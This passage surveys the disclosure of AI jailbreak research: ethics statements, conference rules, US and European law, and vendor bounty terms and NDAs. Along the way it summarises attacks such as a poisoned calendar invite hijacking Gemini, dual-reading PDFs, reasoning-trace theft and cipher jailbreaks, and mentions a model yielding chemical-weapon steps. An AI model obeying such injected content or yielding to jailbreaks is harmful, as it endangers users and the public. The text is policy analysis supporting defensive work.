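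### What researchers said they did in 2025 and 2026

Many papers on attacks now include an ethics statement in which the researchers say whom they told and what they left out. These statements are self-reported, and the ones discussed here are not a representative sample, but they differ too much to reflect a single custom.

Researchers commonly notify the developers of the models they attack. *Exploiting Latent Space Discontinuities for Building Universal LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) omits its malicious prompts, and its researchers told every affected organisation in advance. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) sent technical reports on the attack in *Automated jailbreak attack targeting multiple defense strategies* to OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek and Anthropic on 21 January. *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (2026) studies PDF files that look different to a person and to a model. Its researchers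 contacted all seven vendors before submission, but had to use whatever channels were available, including product-feedback forms.

Few of these statements give the developer a date, and fewer report a fix. When Wang and colleagues' paper was about to circulate, four months after the companies received their reports, the researchers wrote only that the process was continuing, which leaves unclear how much the companies had fixed. Teams also report varied responses from developers. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a helpful exchange with OpenAI within days, no meaningful feedback from Anthropic and no reply from Google, and adds that such attacks are inherently hard to fix.

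Providers responded most clearly to an attack that looked more like a software flaw. In May 2026, a researcher named Green disclosed that some companies' systems accepted hidden reasoning records from one another or from other conversations, and said the providers had not acknowledged any security implications. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) then showed how to extract the contents of such records, and found 182 passwords and other credentials and 367 pieces of personal information in public datasets. The team gave the providers full technical details before publishing in August. All the providers acknowledged the report, and afterwards the team could no longer carry out the attacks. The paper did not say what the providers had changed, but the timing suggests that a demonstration with real victims achieved more than Green's warning.

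Researchers who attack AI agents, which act on a user's behalf, tend to follow software disclosure practice more closely. At Black Hat in August 2025, Ben Nassi, Stav Cohen and Or Yair showed how a poisoned calendar invitation could take control of Google's Gemini assistant. They had told Google in February, and it had added protections before the talk. *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (2026) notified three organisations on the same day in July 2026 and set a 90-day embargo, ending on 4 October. Its first public version left out the exploits and their exact locations in the code. Google's reward programme declined the reports, so the embargo gave Google time to fix something that the programme had not accepted as its problem.

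Researchers sometimes post a preprint before they have notified every affected vendor. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026), a study of prompt injections that lie dormant until triggered, appeared while the researchers were still notifying vendors. They published only combined success rates and said they would withhold the dataset, the attack generator and all product-specific details until every vendor had had time to fix the flaw. This approach lets academics claim priority without helping attackers much. The people who found a universal jailbreak went further in July 2026 and withheld the method itself.

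### What withholding leaves out

Removing the obviously harmful material from a paper can leave in the part that is useful to an attacker. Wang and colleagues replaced the forbidden requests in their jailbreak templates with placeholders, and locked the models' answers in an archive whose password was meant for reviewers. The placeholders do more to protect readers from offensive text than to prevent attacks, because an attacker already knows what he wants to ask and would struggle to write the template. The researchers released the templates and code for making more because defenders need to study the patterns that get past filters. That need is real, and several of the models they had tested were old by then.

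*ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) used one language model to attack three others and recorded four jailbreaks in 15 conversations. Owiredu-Ashley withheld the successful prompts, offering them to other researchers on request. But he released the system, including an attacking model he had trained not to refuse, and someone who can run that model has less need of the prompts.

He also notified none of the three developers, because the jailbreaks relied on familiar tactics, such as presenting a request as academic research, and he saw no new technical vulnerability to report. The distinction is reasonable, since a developer gains little from hearing that such tactics exist. But three of his four jailbreaks worked on the first attempt against current models, and a developer might well want to know which old tactics still work on its newest product. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) also used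 attacks that were already public, but it reported its findings to five organisations and acknowledged that its results would reveal which attack works best on which model.

Other researchers argue for openness. *Context Over Content* (2026) found that AI systems that grade other models' answers for safety were more lenient when told that a bad grade would have consequences. The team released all its code and prompts, arguing that silence was riskier because such graders are already widely used. This is persuasive, since hundreds of organisations might be relying on a faulty grader and no single vendor could warn them all. *Moral Combat* (2026) explains how to disguise harmful requests as moral ones. Its argument for publishing is more general, that transparency pushes developers to build better guardrails. Its ethics statement does not mention telling developers first, which would have put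 the same pressure on them with little downside.

*OTTER* (2026) gives another reason. Its researchers told OpenAI before submitting, but they considered the weakness a design problem rather than a specific bug, and said that describing such weaknesses publicly was standard practice in security. Security researchers do often describe broad classes of flaws, but Kaminsky's DNS flaw was also a design flaw, and he withheld its details for months so that vendors could work around it.

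The best count of how often researchers report jailbreaks comes from *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2025, updated 2026), an audit of 54 papers on AI agents that break into computer systems. Nine of the papers described getting around a model's guardrails, and none of them said that anyone had reported this to the model's provider. In one paper, the researchers found a conventional software vulnerability and did report it to the vendor. The numbers are small, and some researchers may have sent reports without mentioning them. But the contrast suggests that many people who would routinely report a software flaw regard jailbreaking a model as a chore to get through before an experiment.

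Happe and Cito also found that 57% of the papers acknowledged that others could misuse the work, but only 15% described a concrete measure against misuse. 91% explained how the researchers had kept the experiment itself under control. Twenty-one of the 54 teams released their code, another six printed offensive prompts, and four said they had withheld or restricted their code for security reasons. Most of these papers appeared before conferences tightened their rules for 2026, so they are a better guide to earlier habits than to current ones.

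### What conferences now require

Security conferences have begun to make disclosure a condition of acceptance. For its 2026 symposium, USENIX listed jailbreaks among the attacks that papers could cover. It expected researchers to report a vulnerability as soon as they found it, or to argue convincingly that waiting would be better for users. It might reject a paper whose authors did neither. Authors also had to include an appendix on ethics, and USENIX reminded them that not publishing is sometimes the most ethical choice.

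The same symposium also required authors to share research code and data publicly and permanently or face rejection, even after acceptance, according to the *Ethics and open science policy* on secartifacts, a site about the review of such material. These rules could conflict for someone with a working jailbreak generator. The USENIX call for 2027 addresses this by accepting "adversarial risk" as a reason not to release something, though reviewers can still examine the material in confidence. Authors may also ask to hold back an accepted paper until the symposium opens on 11 August 2027. The call strongly encourages an ethics appendix but no longer requires one.

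The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, another leading conference, requires authors submitting papers for 2027 to disclose vulnerabilities by the deadline for answering reviewers, and grants longer delays only in exceptional cases. Its rule covers "any other kind of vulnerability in deployed systems", which seems broad enough to include a jailbreak. The conference recommends earlier disclosure and expects authors to avoid needless harm, but it also lets them post a preprint and give talks during review, so the public may see an attack well before the disclosure deadline. Some other conferences have looser rules. All six security conferences that Happe and Cito compared could reject papers on ethical grounds, but only four asked for coordinated disclosure when it applied.

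Machine-learning conferences ask for less. The NeurIPS *Code of Ethics*, which the *Main Track Handbook* incorporates, tells authors who expose a vulnerability to follow "the responsible disclosure procedures of the system owners". This lets the company set the terms, including how long researchers must wait before publishing. CERT/CC and Project Zero adopted deadlines to prevent that. The rule also gives little guidance if the company has no procedure for jailbreaks. The code also asks authors to supply whatever others need to reproduce their results, as is the field's older custom.

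ICLR encourages authors to submit code and recommends an ethics statement, but for its 2027 conference it requires only a statement about their use of AI. It describes its *Code of Ethics* as a set of principles, not as prescriptive. A researcher could therefore probably submit a jailbreak paper to ICLR without saying whether the developer knew about the attack, whereas the IEEE symposium would require an explanation to reviewers if the jailbreak had not been disclosed.

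## 2015 to 2026: legal protection for researchers, and its gaps for AI testing

A researcher who reports a jailbreak to the developer, as some security conferences now expect, usually also gives the developer written evidence of breaking its terms of use. People who report software flaws have long faced similar legal risks. Between 2015 and 2022, they gained three protections in the United States: an exemption from section 1201 of the DMCA, a Supreme Court ruling that narrowed the main computer crime law, and a promise of restraint from federal prosecutors.

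### Breaking the lock, but not handing out the key

Every three years the Librarian of Congress, on the advice of the Copyright Office, can exempt certain uses from section 1201's ban on breaking copyright locks. In 2015 the Librarian granted the first broad exemption for good-faith security research. It covered software in consumer devices, cars and some medical devices, if the researcher had acquired the device lawfully. In 2018 the Librarian dropped the list of device types.

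Both versions protected only research that broke no other law, so a researcher who violated a computer crime statute also lost the copyright protection. The Librarian removed that condition in 2021. GitHub welcomed the wider exemption in *The Copyright Office expands your security research rights* (2021) but noted that these exemptions lapse unless someone gets them renewed.

The exemption covers breaking a digital lock but not supplying others with the means to break it. The U.S. Copyright Office explained in the notice that opened the current round that the rulemaking cannot grant exemptions from the separate ban on supplying those means. The exemption therefore helps people find flaws but does little for those who want to show how an attack works. It would not have protected Felten in 2001, because the letter that stopped his talk was about publication.

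### Van Buren and the limits of "authorized access"

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) makes it a crime to access a computer "without authorization" or to exceed authorized access. Prosecutors had argued that people exceed their authorized access when they use a computer for a purpose its owner forbids. On that reading, violating a website's terms of use could be a federal crime.

The Supreme Court rejected the argument in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had taken money to look up a licence plate in a database he used for his work. The Court held that his motive was irrelevant because he was allowed to access the database. Someone exceeds authorised access only by entering files or other parts of a computer that are off limits to them.

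The ruling helps defendants in civil suits under the CFAA as well as in prosecutions, because both depend on the same definition. But a company can still sue for breach of contract. The Court also left open whether a contract or written policy can put something off limits, or only a technical barrier can.

### The prosecutors' promise

On 19 May 2022 the Justice Department told its prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the CFAA, according to Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Clarifies It Won't Charge Good-Faith Cybersecurity Research With Violating CFAA* (2022). To qualify, researchers must try to avoid harming anyone. They must also use what they learn primarily to promote the "security or safety" of the class of devices or online services they test, or of the people who use them, as quoted in Mondaq's *New DOJ CFAA Enforcement Policy Offers Solace*. The policy excludes anyone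 who looks for security holes in order to extort the owner. Prosecutors must consult the department's computer crime specialists before bringing charges, according to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ's Revised Prosecutorial Guidelines*.

Because the definition covers how researchers use their findings, the way they present a flaw can affect whether they qualify. A researcher who reports a flaw, waits for a fix and then gives a talk without working code has a strong claim. That claim would be weaker if the researcher had found the flaw in the same way but posted an exploit to embarrass the vendor.

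In a 2026 keynote at the BSides conference in Las Vegas, Leonard Bailey, who led the department's cybersecurity unit, described how the policy came about. According to *How Hackers Helped the DOJ Protect Security Researchers*, a summary by the advocacy group Disclose.io, he began his account in 2012 with the prosecution of Aaron Swartz, an activist who faced felony charges for downloading academic articles in bulk. Researchers and prosecutors then started meeting. Bailey recalled an early "kumbaya moment" after which people felt heard but nothing had changed. Progress came later, through months of weekly phone calls about where to draw the line between research and crime.

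Bailey was describing his own department's success to a friendly audience, and lawyers were less sure how much had changed. Morrison Foerster's *Justice Department Revises Cyber Crime Charging Policy to Shield Good-Faith Security Research* describes the policy as formalising a position the department had long held. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* says it is unclear whether prosecutors would handle cases differently, and notes that the policy does not affect state law or civil claims. Defendants cannot rely on the policy in court, according to the journalist Brian Krebs, quoted in Dissent's *What Counts as "Good Faith Security Research?"* (2022). The department could also withdraw it. A new statute would be more secure, but Bailey doubts that one is coming soon, according to Whittaker's *The top highlights from Black Hat, Def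 Con, and BSides Las Vegas* (2026).

The gap for civil claims is the most serious one for speakers. None of the eight disputes from Blackboard's in 2003 to the Tor talk in 2014 was a federal prosecution, so the 2022 policy would not have stopped any of them. Companies still threaten speakers. Two researchers, Omo and Rowley, found ways to open electronic safes that use Securam locks and told the company in spring 2024. According to a news report that Schneier quoted, Securam warned that it would consult its lawyers about "trade libel", meaning false statements that damage a business, if they went public. They dropped their plan to speak at DEF CON that year. They gave the talk in 2025, after the EFF agreed to represent them for free, and left out details that would help others copy the technique. Securam's threat did not depend on how they had found the flaws, so neither the copyright exemption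 nor *Van Buren* gave them a defense against it.

### The request for an AI exemption

In the 2024 round of the section 1201 rulemaking, Jonathan Weiss asked for an exemption that would let researchers bypass access controls on generative AI systems to study their biases. The existing security exemption fit this work poorly because bias is not obviously a security flaw, and testers of commercial models usually work on the developer's computers rather than on devices they have bought.

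Supporters argued that fear of legal action was deterring useful work. In a joint letter with a group of academics, the Hacking Policy Council (2024), which lobbies for security researchers, cited the many signatories of an open letter calling for legal protection. Participants in a hearing that April included HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties; Shayne Longpre, a doctoral student at MIT; and the bodies that license the copy protection on DVDs and Blu-ray discs (U.S. Copyright Office, 2024). IBM's *Debate rages over DMCA Section 1201 exemption for generative AI* quotes opponents who thought the request too broad and the evidence for it "sparse, undeveloped".

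The Librarian turned the request down that October. The Copyright Office accepted that the research was important but concluded that the obstacles to it came from AI companies' control over their own platforms, not from section 1201 (Law360, *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout*, 2024; OlarteMoure, *AI security research under DMCA*). The Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, which advises the Office, disagreed. Suzy Wilson, one of the Office's lawyers, told IPWatchdog that the refusal was not a judgement on the policy behind the research (*Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking*, 2024).

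The Copyright Office's reasoning was partly good news for jailbreakers. Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A partial win for AI red teaming from the Copyright Office* highlights the conclusion that common AI research techniques do not by themselves violate section 1201. The center runs the Hacking Policy Council, which had asked for that clarification, so it had reason to present the outcome as a success. But the conclusion makes sense, because asking a program for an answer, even with an unusual prompt, is quite different from removing the encryption on a film. A court could still disagree, and an attack that defeats a real access control, such as one used to copy a model's software, would remain legally risky.

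A new round is under way. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) lists 43 petitions to renew existing exemptions and announces that the Office will recommend renewing all the exemptions except the one for repairing medical devices. The security exemption should therefore continue until October 2030. Disclose.io's newsletter, *Policy Pulse* (2026), reports that four petitions asked for its renewal and notes that this round is the first chance to argue again for an AI exemption. Supporters of new exemptions have until 7 December 2026 to submit evidence, and opponents have until 22 February 2027. Given the Office's reasons in 2024, a second request for an AI exemption would need examples of researchers whom section 1201 itself had stopped.

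### Is a jailbreak unauthorised access?

The CFAA is harder to apply to a jailbreak. Bailey, who looked into how it applies to research on AI models before he retired, told the BSides audience that the question was unsettled. He asked whether a prompt can count as unauthorised access when the computer is meant to take the user's commands.

*Van Buren* favours the jailbreaker, because a customer with a valid account is using a service that is open to them, and breaking the terms of use resembles misusing a database one is allowed to access. A developer could reply that its safeguard classifier is a technical barrier that the jailbreaker has bypassed. That argument seems weak for an ordinary chatbot, because the classifier controls what the model answers, not which parts of the computer a user may enter. It is much stronger when a prompt makes an AI agent open another customer's files, which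 is close to a conventional break-in.

The 2022 policy offers some reassurance, since its definition covers online services and mentions safety as well as security. But it applies to testing for a "security flaw or vulnerability", and prosecutors might not count every kind of bad output as one. Someone who gets a model to explain how to attack a power station has a better case for being covered than someone who measures political bias.

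Many researchers now use one AI system to attack another, which raises the question of who is accessing the target. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered Amazon's complaint about Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity that can shop for its user. *Policy Pulse* reports that the court treated Comet as a tool and held that the user, not Perplexity, was probably the one accessing Amazon's site. By the same reasoning, a researcher who uses an automated attacker on a chatbot would be responsible for what it accesses. The ruling covered only the CFAA and a similar California law, so Amazon can still pursue its contract and tort claims.

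### Closing the account

An AI developer rarely needs to go to court to stop a researcher, because it can close the researcher's account. Its monitoring may flag a careful tester and a criminal for the same prompts. The film artist Reid Southen said that the image-generator company Midjourney banned him in late 2023 after he posted generated images that closely resembled scenes from films.

Developers of hosted AI models can cut off a researcher's access, which most vendors in the older disputes couldn't do. Cisco could sue Lynn, but it couldn't stop him or anyone else from studying a router they owned. A researcher who loses access to a hosted model can't finish an experiment, check whether a fix works or repeat a demonstration for sceptics. Opening another account may also increase the researcher's legal risk. In 2016 the Ninth Circuit held that a company had violated the CFAA by continuing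 to access Facebook after Facebook told it to stop.

Developers need to be able to ban accounts, because bans are one of their main defences against real misuse and anyone can claim to be a researcher. But a ban leaves no court record, and researchers whose work depends on continued access are the most likely to keep quiet to avoid one. Researchers don't risk losing an account when they study open-weight models, which may lead some to choose those over the commercial models that more people use.

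### Proposals for a safe harbour

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, a 2024 paper by Longpre and colleagues, proposed that AI developers make two voluntary commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a developer would promise not to sue over good-faith research that followed accepted disclosure rules. Under a technical safe harbour, it would protect the researchers who did such work from losing their accounts. The paper suggested letting an independent body, such as a university, decide who qualifies, or giving suspended researchers a transparent appeal. Either measure would make it harder for a developer to admit friendly researchers and shut out its critics.

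The technical safe harbour addresses the obstacle that the Copyright Office said it could not remove. It is also riskier for the developer, which would have to leave an account open while someone extracted dangerous material. A reasonable version would have to limit what researchers may keep and publish.

Longpre and more than thirty co-authors developed the idea in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025). A co-author's summary on the website of Bugcrowd, another bug bounty company, describes a standard form for reporting flaws, clear rules about what outsiders may test, and exemptions from liability for people who follow those rules. When a flaw affects several developers, a central body would forward the report to them. According to the summary, hackers who fear legal trouble often stay silent or disclose flaws informally instead of reporting them to the company. The summary gives no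 figures for this, and Bugcrowd would profit from more reporting programmes. But if the claim is right, developers that threaten researchers lose reports they could use.

HackerOne turned part of this into standard terms in January 2026. A company that adopts them agrees to treat good-faith AI testing as authorised, to take no legal action over it and to waive conflicting terms of use. This covers the contract claims that *Van Buren* and the Justice Department did not address, but the agreement applies only to the company's own systems. A jailbreak often transfers to other developers' models, so a researcher who tests it on several of them needs the same agreement from each developer. Some companies also want researchers to sign a non-disclosure agreement in return.

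Governments have begun to recommend such promises for software. In July 2026 American, British, Dutch and Japanese agencies published a joint guide to running a disclosure programme, which includes a sample safe-harbour clause, *Policy Pulse* reported. The clause protects researchers who make a good-faith effort to comply, so an honest mistake should not expose them to a lawsuit. The guide does not require companies to adopt the clause.

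### Ten state bills

American states have been regulating AI developers without protecting the people who test their models. Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) examined ten measures in seven states. Four had become law, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. The measures require large developers to take steps such as publishing safety plans, assessing catastrophic risks and reporting incidents. None of the ten makes researchers liable for anything or gives them a safe harbour.

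Disclose.io worries that AI bills could indirectly lead developers to block requests from authorised testers. One in Michigan would require developers to plan for cyberattacks "conducted by or assisted by" a model, and doesn't distinguish a criminal from a tester hired by the system's owner. It applies only to disasters with more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, which no authorised test would approach. But a filter can't determine how much damage will follow from a request, so a developer that must show it is preventing such attacks may block anything that resembles one. Disclose.io calls this an inference and acknowledges that developers were refusing such requests before the bills existed.

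Connecticut's law comes closest to a solution because it defines a cyberattack as access without authorisation or beyond it. Authorised tests are therefore not among the dangers developers must plan for, though developers may still refuse to help with them.

The analysis is mainly about people who use AI models to test other systems. These measures do no more for people who attack the models themselves. A developer required to assess catastrophic risks has a reason to want reports of serious jailbreaks, but it can still ban the person who sends one.

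### Britain and the European Union

British law protects researchers even less. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 has no defence for good-faith research, and the one the government has drafted is narrow. According to an analysis that *Policy Pulse* reported in June 2026, it would cover about 300 of the country's 69,600 security professionals, because it is limited to British nationals with a particular professional title. It would also protect only scanning, so it would not cover a researcher who went on to demonstrate an attack. A cross-party group in the House of Lords has proposed an amendment requiring a review of whether researchers need a broader defence, but a committee had not reached it by early September (*Policy Pulse*).

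Legal protection in the EU varies by country. In August 2026 Germany's computer science society called for changes to the country's hacking laws. One of these laws makes it a crime to supply some of the tools that security testing requires, which is a particular problem for anyone who wants to publish code with a talk. The society cited Belgium, Poland and Portugal as countries that already give ethical hackers reliable legal protection, as *Policy Pulse* reported.

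Latvia's defence ministry proposed a legal right to look for flaws in the systems of essential services and critical infrastructure. According to *Policy Pulse*, an organisation could not use the terms of its reporting programme to narrow this right, a feature that AI researchers elsewhere would welcome. But researchers could lose their protection if a fragile system failed during a careful test. They also could not exploit a flaw to verify its impact, which would rule out many proofs of concept. In June, a month before the ministry opened its consultation, Latvian police started criminal proceedings against a security expert, Elvis Strazdiņš, after he publicly analysed a breach at the state forestry company.

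## 2023 to 2026: where jailbreaks can be reported, and on what terms

Legal protection doesn't help a researcher much if the company has nobody to receive a report. Many AI vendors give outsiders no way to report a flaw, and most of the policies that mention jailbreaks exclude them.

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, examined 264 companies from lists of AI products that the market research firm Gartner compiles for corporate buyers. They looked for a reporting policy on each company's website, on bug bounty platforms and through search engines. For 96 companies (36%), they found no channel for reporting any kind of flaw. Only 48 (18%) mentioned AI flaws in their policies. The earliest mention dates from December 2018, when the travel site Tripadvisor excluded its AI product from its bug bounty. Companies that supply AI models did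 better, with 92% having a channel and about half mentioning AI.

Of the eleven policies that mentioned jailbreaking, only three accepted reports of it. All nine policies that mentioned improper access to data accepted such reports, as did nine of the ten that mentioned model extraction (the theft of a model's parameters or behaviour) and ten of the fourteen that mentioned prompt injection. Vendors were much more willing to accept reports of flaws that broke a familiar security rule or threatened their own property than reports of problems with what the model said.

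Eleven policies is a small number, and a company whose policy doesn't mention AI may still accept a report. The maker of the coding tool Cursor, for example, had fixed a prompt injection flaw although its policy did not mention AI. The sample leaves out most small firms that build on other companies' models, and these firms probably offer researchers even less. The data end in August 2025, and companies were changing their policies often by then. Piao and colleagues studied what companies promised, not whether they answered reports.

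### Bounties for chemical and biological jailbreaks

OpenAI and Anthropic pay for reports of some of the most dangerous jailbreaks, but on restrictive terms. As recently as August 2024, no technology company had a formal process for paying outsiders who found safety flaws in a chatbot's answers, according to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024). Anthropic was then starting to test an invitation-only process with HackerOne, and gave everyone else an email address for safety reports.

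The following May, Anthropic (2025) offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak that could draw out information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Participants attacked an unreleased version of its safeguard classifiers, so only people it invited could take part. Anthropic said it limited participation so that it could respond to submissions promptly. The round ended after a few days, and its participants moved to a new programme for Claude Opus 4.

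OpenAI sets a more specific test. In July, OpenAI (2025) asked selected entrants to find a single prompt that would get the model to answer ten forbidden questions about biology and chemistry in a new chat. It offered $25,000 for the first success and $10,000 to the first team to succeed with several prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), launched in April, had five questions and also required the prompt to avoid triggering moderation. That July, OpenAI (2026) turned this into an ongoing private programme and doubled the reward to $50,000. Applicants give their affiliation and experience, and those OpenAI accepts must sign an NDA.

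The developer also grades the result. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that participants cannot see the rubric, and that a company which boasts of its model's resistance to attack has a reason to undergrade a successful one. OpenAI's main prize leaves less room for biased grading than they suggest, because a prompt must get all five answers to win. But OpenAI must still decide whether each answer counts, and it pays for partial successes at its own discretion. A participant who disagrees can't show the work to an outside expert without breaking the NDA.

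Ordinary software flaws can pay much better than jailbreaks. In November 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported the new maximum for exceptional critical findings in OpenAI's main bug bounty, which is more than three times the reward for a universal biological jailbreak. Jailbreakers can also look for money in contests. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) described one with $300,000 in prize money for ways to jailbreak models from leading AI companies.

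### Silence after the fix

The NDAs matter most to anyone who hopes to present an attack. OpenAI's covers "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications". According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic's bars participants from disclosing "any jailbreaks/vulnerabilities (even resolved ones)" outside the programme without the company's express consent. Participants therefore can't count on being able to give a talk even after the developer has fixed the problem, whereas software researchers usually can.

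The NDAs may also stop a researcher from warning other developers. A universal jailbreak often works on several companies' models, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave found no clear permission to report one to a second company after submitting it to the first. If an NDA forbids this, the second company's users could remain exposed to an attack the first company already knows about.

Researchers can refuse such terms, as Felten's team did in the music industry's contest and as some experts do now, but they then have no comparable way to report a chemical or biological jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote a user of the forum Hacker News who was interested in the GPT-5.5 bounty but thought an NDA in this field was "a lot to ask". They also quote Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty and asks why anyone would sign an NDA "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong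 with them".

Developers have good reasons for some of this secrecy. A submission may contain a working prompt and the dangerous answers it produced. An attacker might adapt the prompt after a fix, and the answers remain useful whatever happens to the model. Vetting participants also makes it less likely that a bounty will attract someone who wants those answers.

But the danger of a leak does not justify hiding that somebody found a universal jailbreak, or how long the developer took to block it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that NDAs continue to cover harmful answers and full prompts, while letting researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed period. Researchers could also notify governments and any other developer whose models are vulnerable. Letting them notify other developers is especially easy to defend, because those developers can block the attack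 and have their own reasons not to publicise it.

### An open programme for cyber jailbreaks

Anthropic has already accepted looser terms for one kind of jailbreak. In July 2026, it opened an unpaid reporting programme on HackerOne for jailbreaks that get Claude Fable 5 to help with hacking. The US government had earlier suspended access to the model because of a reported jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing an NDA. Researchers may tell other affected companies, and may publish once they have coordinated the timing with Anthropic.

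Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic treats cyber jailbreaks differently because of outside pressure, not because they are less dangerous. The timing supports them, but the subject also matters, because defenders can patch a software flaw once they know about it and have no comparable fix for a chemical weapon. This is a good reason for stricter rules on chemical and biological jailbreaks, though it doesn't explain why a researcher shouldn't warn another developer about one.

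Anthropic has also published a draft of its severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, so researchers can see how it plans to judge their work. It scores four characteristics of a jailbreak and adds up the scores to get a level from 0 to 4. It may then raise the level, for example if it can't quickly block the technique, but it may not lower it. This limits how far Anthropic can play down a finding, although it still assigns the scores itself. According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic is developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners because the industry has no consistent way to assess jailbreaks. If they all adopted it, researchers could compare the levels that different companies assign.

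Researchers who have to coordinate timing with a company may still wait a long time to publish. In the May 2026 terms of its separate bounty for software flaws, Anthropic says it fully supports researchers' right to publish and promises to acknowledge a report within three business days. But under the same terms, researchers may not reveal even that a flaw exists until they have written confirmation from the company, and there is no deadline for that confirmation. CERT/CC adopted its 45-day deadline to prevent such open-ended waits.

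### Reporting without a programme

Many jailbreaks fall outside all of these programmes. In March, OpenAI (2026) launched a public bounty for safety problems that aren't conventional security flaws. The bounty accepts prompt injections that hijack a victim's AI agent, provided the attack works at least half the time, but it excludes jailbreaks. OpenAI gives the example of a jailbreak that only makes a model use rude language or repeat something easy to find with a search engine. It is reasonable not to pay for those, but the exclusion also covers much more serious jailbreaks, which OpenAI handles through occasional or private programmes.

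Anthropic's bounty for software flaws excludes jailbreaks too, but in the terms Anthropic gives an email address for reporting them and asks for enough detail to reproduce the problem. A researcher outside the bounties can therefore report a chemical or biological jailbreak to Anthropic, but without clear terms on when they may publish or whether anyone will respond. Barton-Cooper and Gleave slightly overstate the problem when they write that such a researcher has nowhere safe to report one.

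Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) also exclude jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. SpaceXAI directs reports about its models to an email address. Barton-Cooper wrote to that address in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak, and included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automatic reply. This is one person's experience, but the report clearly deserved an answer.

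| Channel | Who can use it | Terms or response |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's biological bounty | Applicants OpenAI accepts | $50,000 for a universal jailbreak; NDA |
| Anthropic's chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear bounty | Applicants Anthropic accepts | Up to $25,000 in the May 2025 round; NDA that also covers fixed flaws |
| Anthropic's cyber programme | Anyone | No payment or NDA; publication after agreeing on timing |
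| Anthropic's email address for jailbreaks | Anyone | No promised reward |
| Google's in-product tools | Users of the product | No guarantee of a response |
| SpaceXAI's safety address | Anyone | Automatic reply in Barton-Cooper's case |

A company may also act on a report without telling the researcher. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* may be an example. The team sent its report to a researcher at Anthropic, who assured them that the right people in the company had been told. The team had recommended making a particular setting compulsory, and in June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, the first of its models in which that setting is compulsory. The team would like to think they contributed to the decision but cannot tell. They also noticed that Google's Gemini 3 Flash had begun to give shorter and less detailed harmful answers, but they don't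 know why.

The team is withholding its code until the companies have dealt with the attack. If the companies don't say when they have, the researchers must keep testing the models themselves and guess when it is safe to publish.

### Google's case against jailbreak reports

Google has given the fullest public reasons for leaving jailbreaks out. Piao and colleagues quote its explanation that a jailbreak affects only "a user's own session" and that fully preventing such attacks may be impossible. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Google also says the problem needs "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts" and so relies on reporting tools inside its products. OpenAI has similarly argued that these problems are not separate flaws it can fix directly.

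The argument about sessions follows the logic of ordinary security. When an attacker uses prompt injection to read someone else's email, the victim needs the vendor's protection, but a user who tricks a chatbot into insulting them harms nobody else. This reasoning fails when the user asks for help with a weapon, because the possible victims are not in the conversation.

Google's argument about long-term work is stronger. A bug bounty works best when a company can confirm a flaw, fix it and close the report. Jailbreaks come in so many variants that a company might pay for hundreds of them without making its model much safer, while its staff sort through many trivial submissions. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defensive methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from only a few examples, which would make individual reports valuable even if new classes keep appearing. Google's argument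 is a good reason not to pay for every jailbreak, but it doesn't rule out a staffed channel for reporting serious ones.

Google's own tools are a poor substitute for such a channel. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried them and found that a user can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, or report it as illegal, though Google warns on the legal form that it may take no action. Neither option lets the user explain the method behind a jailbreak, which is what people working on a long-term solution would most need to know.

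### A wider definition of a flaw

One way to bring jailbreaks into scope is to broaden what counts as reportable. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee proposed *coordinated flaw disclosure*, which extends coordinated disclosure beyond security vulnerabilities to other harmful or unintended behaviour. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) draws partly on that proposal to define a flaw as any conditions or behaviour that allow someone to violate an explicit or implicit policy about safety, security or other undesirable effects.

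Under this definition, a developer could not dismiss a jailbreak just because nobody had stolen any data. If the developer's own policy forbids helping with biological weapons, a prompt that gets such help exposes a flaw. The word "implicit" is harder to apply. A researcher may think a model obviously shouldn't flatter its users, while its developer sees nothing wrong. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that any definition involves choices about acceptable behaviour. Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee suggested an independent panel to settle such disputes, so that the developer would not judge complaints about its own model.

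### One report for many developers

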